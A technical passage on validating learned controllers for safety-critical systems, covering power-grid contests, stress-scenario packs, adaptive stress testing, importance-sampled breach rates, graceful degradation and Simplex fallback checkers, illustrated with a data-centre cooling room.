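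Even this later analysis leaves doubts. In one of the two "nearly impossible" weeks, the winning agent survived a severe outage by taking 20 actions in four hours, some in sequences that human operators would find hard to work out. It then failed after another outage that the organisers thought a human could most probably have handled. If they are right, only something later in the week could have made it nearly impossible.

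The seven adaptability weeks that no agent completed all had 27% or 32% renewables, while at least one agent completed each week with 17% or 22%. The 32% mix was just outside the training range, but 27% was well inside it, so high renewable output was difficult in itself and unfamiliarity can't explain all the failures.

Omnes and colleagues ran several agents with and without the opponent, which makes the effect of the stress easier to see.

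| Agent | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| First place, 2020 robustness track | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Second place | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| Third place | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| Top agent from an earlier contest without an opponent | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Simple rule that reconnects lines | 25.75 | 10.76 |

The third-placed agent had the best score in calm conditions and lost almost 29 points under attack. The agent from the earlier contest lost two thirds of its score. Training against an opponent probably helped the others, though Omnes and colleagues caution that they had only one strong agent from the earlier contest.

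They then simulated the loss of each attackable line at every step and checked for overloads before the agent could respond. The winner was again well ahead, but the second- and third-placed agents did only about as well as the simple reconnection rule. Those two agents probably earned their scores through quick repairs after an outage, while keeping little reserve beforehand. Similarly, a cooling-room controller that runs the room at 26 °C and relies on reacting quickly will fail when a fault leaves it without enough cooling power.

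For the 2021 contest, the organisers made the opponent less predictable. It caused outages at random intervals, about one a day on average, and each lasted between two and eight hours (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to run a power network with trust*). The contest also scored agents' warnings to a human operator, which are relevant to the handover of control. The two best agents each completed 16 of 24 weeks, and they had seven of their eight failed weeks in common.

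These results depend heavily on the opponent's settings. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, tested the 2020 winner on ten three-day scenarios. Without outages, it survived all 864 steps in every scenario. Against an opponent of the same general kind as the contest's but allowed to strike every 50 steps (about four hours), it survived 155 steps on average. Against an opponent trained to find its weaknesses, it survived an average of 7 steps.

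Pan and colleagues also barred the opponent from disconnecting lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout. This is fair to the agents, since no controller could have responded in time. An acceptance report should still list the excluded lines, because losing one is a hazard in the plant even when no controller is to blame.

### Grid tests in 2025 and 2026

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark built with grid operators, extends the contests' ideas. It defines 39 tasks on seven versions of a grid, with month-long episodes. All seven versions include planned maintenance, and four add unforeseen line outages. The benchmark also has variants with explicit safety constraints. It is a better common standard for comparing controllers than the contests, because contest entrants each chose their own inputs and actions.

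Some recent stress tests are small. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) reports that an ordinary learned controller lasted an average of 164 of 200 steps in normal conditions, but fewer than 50 after a forced line outage. A version with a safety filter consistently lasted to the end. But the stress test had only 20 episodes, and even 20 without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of 14%. The filter also checks actions by simulating them, apparently with the same software that runs the test, so the result doesn't show what happens when the filter's model is wrong.

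*Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) tests on five unseen weeks for each grid. Its controller completed all five on the smallest grid, which rules out only weekly failure rates above 45%.

### Why a pass percentage is not a breach rate

A stress-scenario pack gives rare conditions far more weight than they have in service, so a controller's failure rate on the pack is not the rate to expect in service. The best power-grid agents of 2021 failed in a third of their test weeks, but the organisers chose the weeks to include difficult conditions and took out a power line about once a day.

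Converting pack results into a service rate requires the share of days $w_i$ on which each condition occurs. If $p_i$ is the share of those days with a breach, the overall rate is

$$p=\sum_i w_i\,p_i .$$

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose this calculation for automated vehicles in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025). They call the total the probability of failure per scenario, where scenarios are drawn at random in the proportions found on the road.

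Suppose two cooling controllers each face three conditions 100 times.

| Condition | Share of days in service | Breaches, controller A | Breaches, controller B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak demand in hot weather | 3% | 2 | 26 |
| Sensor reads low | 0.5% | 2 | 2 |
| One cooling unit fails | 0.1% | 26 | 2 |

Controllers A and B both pass 90% of their 300 runs. In service, the pack's conditions would cause breaches on about 0.10% of days with A, or roughly one every three years, and on about 0.79% of days with B, or roughly three a year. The pack doesn't cover the other 96.4% of days. If A breaches on 0.1% of those, its total rate doubles.

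The shares are often the weakest part of the calculation. Weather records show how often peak demand occurs, but few operators know how often a sensor reads low, because unnoticed faults aren't recorded. The tester may also have chosen harsher faults than the plant usually has, which would make $p_i$ too high. Reweighting, a technique used with automated searches for failures, can correct for this if the difference is known.

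Passing a stress-scenario pack can show only that constraint breaches are rarer than a stated rate under each condition and severity tested. If the operator requires the controller to survive a particular fault, however rare, failing that scenario is enough to reject the controller.

### Scenarios or random days?

Automated vehicle testing is also divided between chosen conditions and ordinary operation. In mileage-based testing, the vehicle drives and meets situations as they arise, which is like running the cooling controller on randomly drawn days. In scenario-based testing, testers select situations that seem dangerous. Many people assume that scenario-based testing must be better at finding faults.

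Zhao and colleagues show that neither random testing nor scenario testing is always better, using a model in which the system has one fault and testers remove it completely once they find it. Suppose the cooling team can run 300 test days. It can draw them at random or spend 30 days on each of ten scenarios. In both cases below, exactly one of the ten scenarios can reveal the fault.

| When the controller breaches | Chance that 300 random days miss it | Chance that the scenarios miss it |
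|---|---|---|
| On 10% of days with a failed cooling unit, which are 0.5% of all days | 86% | 4% |
| On 1% of warm days, which are 40% of all days | 30% | 74% |

The scenario tests give the dangerous condition a tenth of the test days, so they do better than random testing when it makes up less than a tenth of service days and worse when it makes up more. The second fault also matters more, since it causes about 1.5 breach days a year, while the first causes about one every five years.

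The number of faults found is a poor measure of progress. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM software systems, in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix many such faults and hardly improve safety.

The model assumes a perfect repair, which retraining can't guarantee. It also compares the risk left after finding and fixing faults, whereas an acceptance test measures a frozen controller. In practice, an operator seems to need both random days to measure the overall breach rate and a pack to test conditions too rare to appear among them.

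It is less clear when scenario testing should stop. A common approach is to stop once the tests cover every combination on a list. Zhao and colleagues object that the tester decides how finely to divide a continuous quantity such as sensor bias, and that even full coverage doesn't give an estimate of the remaining risk. Cui and colleagues would stop when new runs add little coverage and reveal few new kinds of failure, and the failure probability has a narrow uncertainty range. This answers part of the objection, but only within one family of scenarios.

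Zhao and colleagues say the stopping point should depend on how much remaining risk the assessor accepts, but they don't give a finished rule. The weighted sum offers a possible rule for the cooling room. If a cooling unit fails on 0.1% of days, 59 clean repeats limit that condition's contribution to 0.005% of all days, provided the tested failures are at least as severe as real ones. With a limit of 0.27%, more repeats of that condition would barely change the total, so the remaining effort should go to more common conditions.

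### Training to the pack

Once a pack is public, developers will train on it. This can produce a better controller, but the pack then measures how well the controller handles those particular tests. The controller could learn to keep extra cooling in reserve just at the times when the published faults occur.

Pan and colleagues' results illustrate the risk. They took the winner of the earlier 2020 contest and trained it further while a program disconnected random lines. It then survived random outages for 102 steps on average, up from 65. Against an opponent trained to find weaknesses, its survival time fell from 46 steps to 24. Chance may explain some of that drop, since there were only three trained versions, but the extra training clearly didn't make it robust in general. Training against that opponent worked much better, raising survival to 308 steps under random outages and 333 under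 the opponent's attacks.

Keeping the test scenarios hidden prevents much of the overfitting to them. In the 2020 contest, teams made more than 2,700 submissions and saw each one's score on the same hidden set of weeks. The final ranking used a different set. Most leading teams scored about the same on both, but one team lost 10 points because it had overfitted to the first.

Suppliers need to know what the controller must withstand, so the operator can publish the hazards and the range of severities while keeping the exact values, times and combinations secret. The hidden pack still becomes less effective with use, because each rejected supplier learns something about it. The operator can replace the scenarios after a few uses and release the old ones for training.

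Good scenarios take work to make, so it is tempting to reuse old ones. Six of the seven weeks that both leading agents failed in 2021 have the same labels as weeks that nobody finished in 2020. The organisers may have reused some of the demand and weather data, though the opponent's attacks were different.

Refreshing the pack makes results from different years hard to compare. The 2021 contest changed the opponent, the available actions and the scoring, so its winner's score of 57.45 can't be compared with the 59.26 from 2020. Running some old controllers on the new pack solves this, much as Omnes and colleagues ran the same agents with and without the opponent. If last year's cooling controller passed 17 of 18 conditions in the old pack but only 14 in the new one, the new pack is harder for it, and a new candidate that passes 16 may well be an improvement. The thermostat should also run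 on every pack, since it never trains on any of them.

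## Can a search for failures give a breach rate?

A stress-scenario pack contains only conditions its writers thought of, and random test days may never produce a rare combination of faults. An automated search can find breaches that both kinds of test miss, because it uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next conditions. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies such a search to the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never hit the vehicle in 2,000 runs with randomly drawn errors, but it did in 94.6% of 300 runs in which a method called adaptive stress testing chose the errors.

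The search picked errors that cause collisions, so the 94.6% is not a collision rate. A search can help estimate a breach rate only if the tester knows how often the chosen conditions occur in service and tests the conditions the search left out.

### Training an adversary

In an ordinary test, the simulator draws disturbances such as sensor noise at random. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set out in full, gives that choice to a second learned policy, the adversary. In the cooling room it would work like this:

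1. Each minute, the adversary chooses a disturbance, such as an error in the temperature reading or a change in heat load.
2. The simulator advances one minute, with the frozen controller responding as usual.
3. The adversary receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability in normal operation as a reward, so unlikely disturbances cost it more.
4. If the room reaches 27 °C, the adversary gets a large bonus. If the day ends without a breach, it gets a penalty that grows with the distance between the highest temperature and the limit.
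5. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the adversary, and the next day begins.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the adversary learns to look for the most likely sequence of disturbances $x_t$ that ends in a breach:

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_T}\ \prod_{t} p(x_t \mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to a breach,}$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the simulation. Without the probability term, the search would mostly find useless failures, since any car will crash if another swerves into it at the last moment. The penalty in step 4 helps the adversary before its first success, because a day that peaked at 26.5 °C is a better lead than one that peaked at 24 °C.

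The method needs no knowledge of the controller's internals. If the simulator's state is also unavailable, the adversary can choose a random seed for each step, and replaying the seeds reproduces the failure. Lee and colleagues used this version on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which they received as compiled software. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) applies the method to image-based controllers by having the adversary disturb their input images.

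Lee and colleagues also describe a differential version that runs two systems side by side and looks for failures that only the new one has. For the cooling room, it would try to find days when the learned controller breaches the constraint and the thermostat doesn't.

### Sampling where pass turns to fail

Boundary-focused sampling is a search for the conditions that separate success from failure. Suppose one of two cooling units shuts itself down (a chiller trip) when the room is at 24 °C. The other unit removes 60 kW, so the room reaches 27 °C after 30 minutes at a heat load of 70 kW, and after 15 minutes at 80 kW. If a tester spreads runs evenly over loads from 40 to 80 kW, half of them fall below 60 kW, where the remaining unit can remove all the heat however long the outage lasts, so they are less informative than runs near the boundary.

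Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, did this in two stages for a simulated robot arm that picks up and places objects. The first 10,000 runs covered eight conditions evenly, including the object's mass and friction. Kim divided the range of each continuous condition into ten bins, kept the bins where the arm succeeded 30–70% of the time, and placed another 10,000 runs where those bins overlapped. With these runs added, a risk model's chance of ranking a random failure above a random success rose modestly, from 75.4% to 78.0%, though the two figures come from different sets of runs.

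Testers can also use a statistical model to choose the points one at a time. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) fit a model that predicts failure from the starting conditions. They usually run the next simulation near the predicted boundary between success and failure, where the predictions are least certain, and sometimes choose a point at random so the search doesn't get stuck in one area.

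These methods can miss small failure regions between tested points. Betschinske and colleagues note that scenario testing often assumes behaviour changes smoothly between tested points, and that this does not hold in general. The assumption seems particularly risky for a neural network.

### REGUARD: searching for avoidable losses

A very hard scenario reveals little about a controller if no controller could have coped with it. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, therefore search for scenarios where the learned controller does badly and an existing method does well. Their system, REGUARD, maximises the regret

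$$R(e)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi} J(\pi';e)-J(\pi;e),$$

where $J$ is the total reward in network scenario $e$, $\pi$ is the learned controller and $\Pi$ is a set of reference methods. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning chooses network conditions such as bandwidth step by step, within limits that keep them feasible. REGUARD runs the controller and the reference methods under identical conditions and rewards the adversary for the gap.

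REGUARD searched for failures in three learned controllers: Sage, which sets sending rates; Pensieve, which chooses video quality; and Park, which assigns jobs to servers. It found scenarios where performance was 43–64% below the reference. These gaps were at least 57% larger than those from the strongest competing search. In the scenarios REGUARD found for Park, the controller sent 76% of jobs to one slow server, although at least one fast server was idle on 98% of steps. Under normal workloads, it sent 6% of jobs to that slow server.

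REGUARD then compares the controller's decisions with the reference's and derives simple rules that correct the action in risky states. On the hardest scenarios, the reported gaps fell by 85% for Pensieve, 80% for Sage and 73% for Park (the paper's abstract gives a range of 79–85%). Retraining Sage on difficult scenarios raised its gap on normal traffic from 0.009 to between 0.078 and 0.148, while with the rules the gap was 0.006. Hè and colleagues also searched again after adding the rules, which matters because a correction can leave other weaknesses or create new ones. After three rounds of search and correction, the average gap the search could find had fallen by about 75% for Pensieve and over 90% for Sage and Park.

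The gaps measure lost performance, not breaches of a hard constraint, and the study doesn't estimate how often the scenarios occur. Regret also excludes failures that every reference method shares. That makes sense when the goal is to find faults to fix, but a breach that would also have occurred under the thermostat still damages equipment and belongs in the breach rate.

### What the share of failures measures

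Warner and colleagues' tuning runs show how much the share of failures depends on the search. The truck's software was the same in every run, but 96% of runs ended in a collision with one learning rate for the adversary, compared with 3% when the rate was higher or lower.

Focusing on the boundary can even make a controller look better. Kim's robot arm succeeded in 33.3% of the evenly spread runs and 63.9% of the boundary runs, because most of the original range was too hard for it and the second stage left out much of that hard part. Neither percentage predicts success in a factory, where the masses and frictions of objects aren't evenly spread.

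### Weighting each result

The weighted sum used for stress-scenario packs needs a separate breach rate for each condition. A search may run each condition only once, so importance sampling weights the individual runs instead. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of condition $x$ in service, $Q(x)$ the probability that the test runs it, and $b(x)$ the chance of a breach under it. The breach rate in service is

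$$p=\sum_x P(x)\,b(x)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,b(x).$$

The second sum is an average over the test's own runs, with each breach multiplied by the weight $P(x)/Q(x)$. With $B_i$ equal to 1 if run $i$ has a breach and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $n$ runs is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,B_i .$$

On average, this gives the true rate, as long as the test has some chance of running every condition that can cause a breach in operation.

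Suppose a chiller trips on 1 day in 1,000. The tester finds 20 breaches in 200 simulated days with a trip and none in 299 simulated days without one.

| | Days with a trip | Ordinary days |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days in service | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share of test days | 40.1% | 59.9% |
| Weight of one breach | 0.0025 | 1.67 |
| Breaches found | 20 of 200 | 0 of 299 |
| Estimated breaches per day in service | 0.0001 | 0 |
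| 95% upper bound | 0.00014 | 0.01 |

The raw share of test days with a breach is 4%, about 400 times the weighted estimate of 0.01%. The simulation produces trips very efficiently, since random testing would need about 200,000 days to include 200 of them.

But the 299 clean ordinary days can't rule out a breach rate as high as 1%, a hundred times the estimated contribution from trips. The operator expects trips to cause one breach every 27 years but can't yet rule out three or four a year on ordinary days. Simulating more trips would hardly change the total bound. Lowering the bound for ordinary days to 0.01% would take 29,956 clean days.

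Betschinske and colleagues describe a similar calculation in ISO 21448, which multiplies the frequency of a trigger by the chance that it leads to a failure. For 95% confidence in the sum in the cooling example, the 5% permitted error has to be split between the two estimates, which raises the bound from 1.01% to about 1.24%.

### Weights that become unstable

In the table, one breach on an ordinary day would have added 0.33% to the estimate, more than thirty times as much as all 20 trip breaches together. An estimate can therefore look precise until a run with a large weight fails. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in language models. If the search rarely samples failures that are fairly common in normal use, the estimate can collapse even as the search finds more failures.

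The problem grows when an adversary chooses a disturbance at every step, because a run's weight is the product of the weights at each step. Over a day of 1,440 one-minute steps, a weight of 1.01 at each step gives the run a weight of about 1.7 million, and a weight of 0.99 at each step gives about one in two million.

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, show that weighting is useful but difficult for learned controllers. They estimated that the original controller for a simulated four-legged robot crossing varied terrain failed in 3.58 of every 10,000 runs. Plain random testing would need about 56,000 runs to find 20 such failures. They then trained a second controller on terrain that a model had scored as risky. Having this controller take over when the risk was high cut the failure rate to 1.47 in 10,000.

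He et al. also tested a real robot arm that picks up a banana, and the weighted failure rate fell from 11.15% to 3.72%. However, the weights in those 50 trials were so uneven that the trials carried about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. He et al. call these estimates imprecise.

Mixing random runs into the search limits the weights. If a share $a$ of the runs comes from the search distribution $S(x)$ and the rest from service conditions, then

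$$\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}=\frac{P(x)}{a\,S(x)+(1-a)\,P(x)}\le\frac{1}{1-a}.$$

With half the runs from each, no weight exceeds 2. Dietrich and colleagues use this limit to put an upper bound on the failure rate. The Clopper–Pearson bound no longer applies, because a weighted result can take values other than 0 and 1. Theirs is

$$p\le\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\beta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)}\,w_{\max},$$

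where $V$ is the variance of the weighted results, $\beta$ the permitted error and $w_{\max}$ the largest possible weight. In their test on a simulated cruise control, this bound approached the true failure rate faster than the usual binomial one.

It works less well for the cooling room. Suppose the tester runs 10,000 days, half drawn from service conditions and half with forced trips, and finds 500 breaches, all on trip days. The estimate is again 0.01%, but the 95% bound is 0.18%. Nearly all of that bound comes from the formula's last term, which allows for breaches with high weights that haven't appeared yet. Plain random testing with one breach in 10,000 days would give a bound of 0.05%, and the formula's weighted bound would become tighter than the plain one only after more than a million days. Bounding the trip days and ordinary days separately, as in the table, gives about 0.08% from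 the same runs. Separate bounds seem the better choice whenever the conditions fall into a few groups with known frequencies.

### Probabilities nobody knows

As with stress-scenario packs, the service probabilities may be only rough estimates. If the records show three trips in 3,000 days, the observed frequency is 0.1%, but the true frequency could be as high as 0.26%, which would make the trips' contribution 2.6 times as large. This difference matters little while the bound for ordinary days is 1%, but it matters more once that bound is tight.

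The frequency can also depend on the controller. Betschinske and colleagues warn against reusing figures from an earlier system when the new one influences which situations it encounters. If the learned controller switches the cooling units on and off more often than the thermostat did, the units may trip more often than the thermostat's records indicate.

The model of sensor errors may itself be wrong. Real sensor errors are expensive to measure, so Warner and colleagues chose a model that represents the largest errors the specification allows. Their model suits a test against a specification, but it can't give a collision rate for a particular sensor. In the cooling room, a model that draws an independent error each minute gives 60 low readings in a row a probability of about one in a billion billion, yet a badly calibrated sensor reads low all day.

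### Missed regions and unrealistic failures

An adversary that has found one way to cause a breach may keep repeating it. Warner and colleagues report this tendency in adaptive stress testing, which they compare with a method that trains a generator of disturbances. The method starts with 500 random sets of errors, keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, retrains the generator on them and repeats. The generator caused collisions in only about 3% of 300 runs, but these collisions were more varied than those from adaptive stress testing and needed errors that were far less unlikely. A few plausible failures may be more useful to an operator than hundreds of versions of an extreme one.

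If the search never enters a failure region, weighting can't restore it, and the estimate may still look stable.

A search can also find failures that couldn't occur in service. Hè and colleagues point out that changing a controller's readings one by one can produce impossible combinations, such as almost full throughput and severe, lasting data loss on the same network connection. Changing the simulated process and letting it generate the readings avoids most of these combinations.

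Testers should also be careful about dismissing failures as unavoidable. Of the nine collisions the generator found, Warner and colleagues classed four as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it could. But on average, the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, so the truck might have avoided some of these collisions by reacting earlier.

### A search that finds nothing

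Suppose an adversary makes 10,000 attempts on the cooling controller and the room never gets above 26.4 °C. The operator can report that this search found no breach, along with the search budget, the disturbances the adversary could choose, the limits on those disturbances, and how close the room came to a breach. The rule of three can't be used to bound the breach rate, because the runs aren't independent draws from service conditions. Lee and colleagues say that search methods of this kind generally can't prove that there are no failures.

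REGUARD's guarantee has a similar limit. Any gap the search finds proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but the tester can't measure how close the search came to the true maximum without already knowing that maximum.

A search may also find no failures because it was poorly tuned, as with the learning rates at which the search found collisions in only 3% of runs. The tester can check this by planting a fault, such as a version of the controller that reacts five minutes late whenever the load exceeds 75 kW. If the search misses the planted fault, finding no failures in the real controller is weak evidence that it has none.

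Random runs within the search can bound the breach rate. If 500 of 1,000 runs are drawn at random from service conditions and none of the 1,000 has a breach, the breach rate in service is below 0.6% with 95% confidence. The bound would be 0.3% if all 1,000 had been random. If the tester instead spreads 299 runs at random over a range of loads and outage lengths and none has a breach, breaches occur in less than 1% of that range, with the same confidence. They could still happen on more than 1% of service days if the plant spends most of its time in the part of the range where they occur.

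## Does the system stay safe when the controller can no longer do its task?

Every controller has conditions it can't handle, and a long enough search will usually find some. Testers therefore need to know whether the controller degrades gracefully, which in the cooling room means giving up its electricity savings before the room overheats. A stress-scenario pack with two severity levels often can't show which happens first, so testers also raise one stress in small steps and measure the electricity savings and room temperature at each step.

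### Raising one stress in steps

Suppose dust slowly blocks both cooling units while the heat load stays at its 80 kW peak. The tester removes 10% of the cooling capacity at a time and repeats the test with the same environment seeds at each capacity level. In these invented results for two learned controllers, each temperature is the highest in any repeat.

| Capacity lost | Electricity saved, A | Highest temperature, A | Electricity saved, B | Highest temperature, B |
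|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 25.1 °C | 14% | 26.0 °C |
| 10% | 10% | 25.3 °C | 14% | 26.3 °C |
| 20% | 5% | 25.8 °C | 13% | 26.8 °C |
| 30% | 0% | 26.5 °C | 12% | 27.9 °C |

Controller A degrades gracefully. Its savings fall to zero by the last step, but the room stays half a degree within the limit. Controller B saves more at every step but breaches the limit somewhere between 20% and 30% capacity loss, a range the tester can narrow with runs at 25%. Testing much beyond 30% is not useful, because the units remove only 80 kW once a third of the capacity is gone, and no controller can keep the room within the limit through a long peak with less.

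Task performance and safety need separate curves because they can fail at different levels of disturbance. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) reports simulations in which a descending drone was pushed with increasing force, and its final distance from the goal and impact speed were recorded separately. The learned controller did very well up to a push of about 1.25 to 1.5 times the drone's maximum thrust. A conventional controller that plans ahead with a model handled larger pushes reasonably well and often reached the goal, but it also often hit the ground too fast, which a score based only on reaching the goal would not have shown.

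If the system includes a safety filter, the frequency of its interventions is a useful third curve to plot. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a learned controller chooses how long to wait before its next control update, and longer waits reduce communication. As the disturbances grew, the filter intervened more often, but every episode finished safely. When the simulated cart and pole were 30% lighter than the model assumed, the controller remained stable, but its average wait fell by 37% and the filter was active 13.91% of the time.

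Researchers often summarize a failure curve by the severity at which half the runs fail. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) does this for walking robots under 60 push conditions. Its new controller, which combines learning with a model, failed half its runs at a leftward push of 4.19 m/s, compared with 2.26 m/s for a purely model-based one. Both completed every undisturbed episode, so a test without pushes would not have distinguished them. For a hard constraint, though, a 50% failure rate is far too high, and the operator needs to know the highest severity at which, say, 59 repeats all finish without a breach.

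A pass for the cooling room could then have three parts:

- At every step up to 30% lost capacity, the room stays below 27 °C in all 59 repeats.
- The savings may fall to zero.
- Once the capacity returns, the room is back below 25 °C within 15 minutes and stays there for half an hour.

The recovery time is realistic, since at full capacity the room cools by 0.4 °C a minute even under peak load.

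### Learned controller, checker and fallback

When conditions are too severe for the learned controller, something else has to keep the process safe. The usual solution, the Simplex architecture, pairs the learned controller with a simpler fallback controller and a checker that switches between them. The learned controller runs as long as the fallback could still bring the process back to safety. If the learned controller's next action would put that in doubt, the checker switches to the fallback. Unlike a safety filter, which may correct a single action, the checker replaces the whole controller until the process has recovered.

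The same arrangement can protect against human error. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out during a hard turn in 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

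Such a system must act well before the process reaches the limit. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but braking can't prevent a crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that meet the constraint now from the smaller set from which the system can keep meeting it. The checker must keep the process in that smaller set. In the Trane buildings, one trigger for the fallback was a limit violation larger than a set tolerance, which would be too late for a hard constraint.

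### The latest safe moment to switch

For the cooling room, the latest safe moment depends on how fast the room can heat up and how long the fallback takes to have an effect. If $r$ is the fastest heating rate and $t_d$ the total delay, the checker must switch before the temperature reaches

$$T_{\text{switch}} = 27 - r\,t_d .$$

As before, the room warms by 0.01 °C a minute for every kilowatt that isn't removed. In the worst case the load is 80 kW and the learned controller has turned the cooling off, so $r$ is 0.8 °C a minute. If the checker reads the temperature once a minute, it can detect a crossing up to a minute late. If a command then takes two minutes to have an effect, the total delay can reach three minutes, during which the room warms by 2.4 °C. The checker therefore has to switch below 24.6 °C.

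If the room is at 23 °C when the cooling stops, it reaches 24.6 °C after two minutes and 27 °C after five. A checker set to 24.5 °C leaves a margin of only 0.1 °C. A sensor that reads 1 °C low has an error ten times that margin.

With a five-minute command delay, the switching temperature falls to 22.2 °C, so the learned controller could hardly operate. The operator could instead forbid it to set the cooling below 40 kW. That halves the worst heating rate and brings the switching temperature back up to 24.6 °C.

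A checker that also accounts for the heat load can be less strict. At 40 kW with no cooling, the room warms by only 1.2 °C in three minutes, so switching just below 25.8 °C is early enough. *Online Learning for Intelligent Thermal Management* (2024) uses a similar threshold for chips in mobile-phone base stations. That threshold is the highest temperature from which the chip should stay within its limit for the next time slot, even at maximum data throughput.

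These calculations are only as accurate as the values used for the heating rate and the delay, so the tester has to measure both. In the research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), testing would likewise supply the calibrated thresholds that a runtime monitor uses.

### Late and missed detection

To test the checker, the tester makes the learned controller fail on purpose, because waiting for a good controller to fail by itself would take far too long. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) did this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, injecting a fault that reversed the steering commands of a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. The checker predicted the robot's state a short time ahead and switched to a fallback if the predicted state was outside the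 region from which the fallback could recover.

The first simulations used the same equations as the checker. With a prediction of one control step (0.05 seconds), four set-ups each ran 1,000 times without a breach. Later tests used a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, and then the real robot. The table gives the largest deviation from the path on circular tracks in any set-up for those two later stages.

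| Look-ahead | Realistic simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The 4,000 clean runs had shown that the switching logic was correct, but they couldn't show how far ahead the checker had to look when its model was wrong. A longer look-ahead compensated for the model's errors, but it also meant taking control away from the main controller earlier. With a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds, the real robot had no breaches in 70 interventions. If those count as independent tests, up to 4% of interventions could still fail.

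Missed detection is harder to test when the learned controller and the checker share equipment. If both use a temperature sensor that reads 3 °C low, the controller cools too little and the checker does not detect the error. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what a safety case for this arrangement must examine, including shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. An operating system crash that also stops the checker or the fallback removes that protection.

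Running two copies of the learned controller wouldn't help much either, since both would have the same design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives this as a reason to use backups with a different algorithm or different sensors. In the cooling room, the checker should have its own thermometer, and the tests should break each shared part in turn.

### False alarms and repeated switching

A checker can catch every problem by switching to the thermostat at the slightest sign of trouble, but then the operator gets little use out of the learned controller. Suppose each false alarm puts the thermostat in control for half an hour. If one check in a thousand raises a false alarm, the thermostat runs the room about 3% of the time. If one in a hundred does, the thermostat runs it 23% of the time, and the operator loses a similar share of the savings.

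Jäger and colleagues had to make this trade-off when they estimated how sharply the path bends. Averaging over many points on the path smooths out noise but can miss a sudden bend that fewer points would catch. They used the long average on the real robot, but still got one brief false alarm when the navigation software replanned the path and caused it to jump. A tester should therefore run the checker through ordinary events, such as a sensor restart or a sudden but harmless rise in load, and count how often it switches.

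Repeated switching is a separate problem. If the checker switches to the fallback at 24.5 °C and switches back as soon as the room is cooler than that, a learned controller that tends to keep the room warm will soon trigger it again. The cooling units would start and stop every few minutes, which wears them out. The two standard remedies are hysteresis, where the threshold for handing control back is stricter than the one for taking over, and a minimum time under the fallback. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a minimum time. *Adaptive Control* (2024) warns that a minimum that is too short can make the process unstable, while one that is too long makes the system slow to respond.

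The tester also needs to check that the fallback can meet the condition for returning control to the learned controller. With the three-minute delay and an 80 kW load, the fallback thermostat lets the room swing between about 21 and 26 °C. If the rule requires the room to stay below 25 °C for half an hour, the learned controller stays locked out until the load falls. The thermostat would also fail the recovery condition set earlier for the learned controller.

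### Handover from a state the fallback cannot recover

The switching temperature of 24.6 °C is based on both cooling units working. If one fails for 20 minutes under a 70 kW load, just as the learned controller has turned the cooling off, the room warms by 2.1 °C during the three-minute delay. The remaining unit then removes 60 kW, so the room warms by another 1.7 °C over the other 17 minutes. The checker would have to switch below 23.2 °C to keep the room within its temperature limit.

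Even that isn't early enough with this thermostat, because it doesn't call for cooling until the room is above 24 °C. If it takes over at 23.2 °C with the cooling off, the room peaks at about 27.7 °C. A test that only checked whether the switch took place would have missed this peak. The remedy is to begin every handover with full cooling, whatever the temperature.

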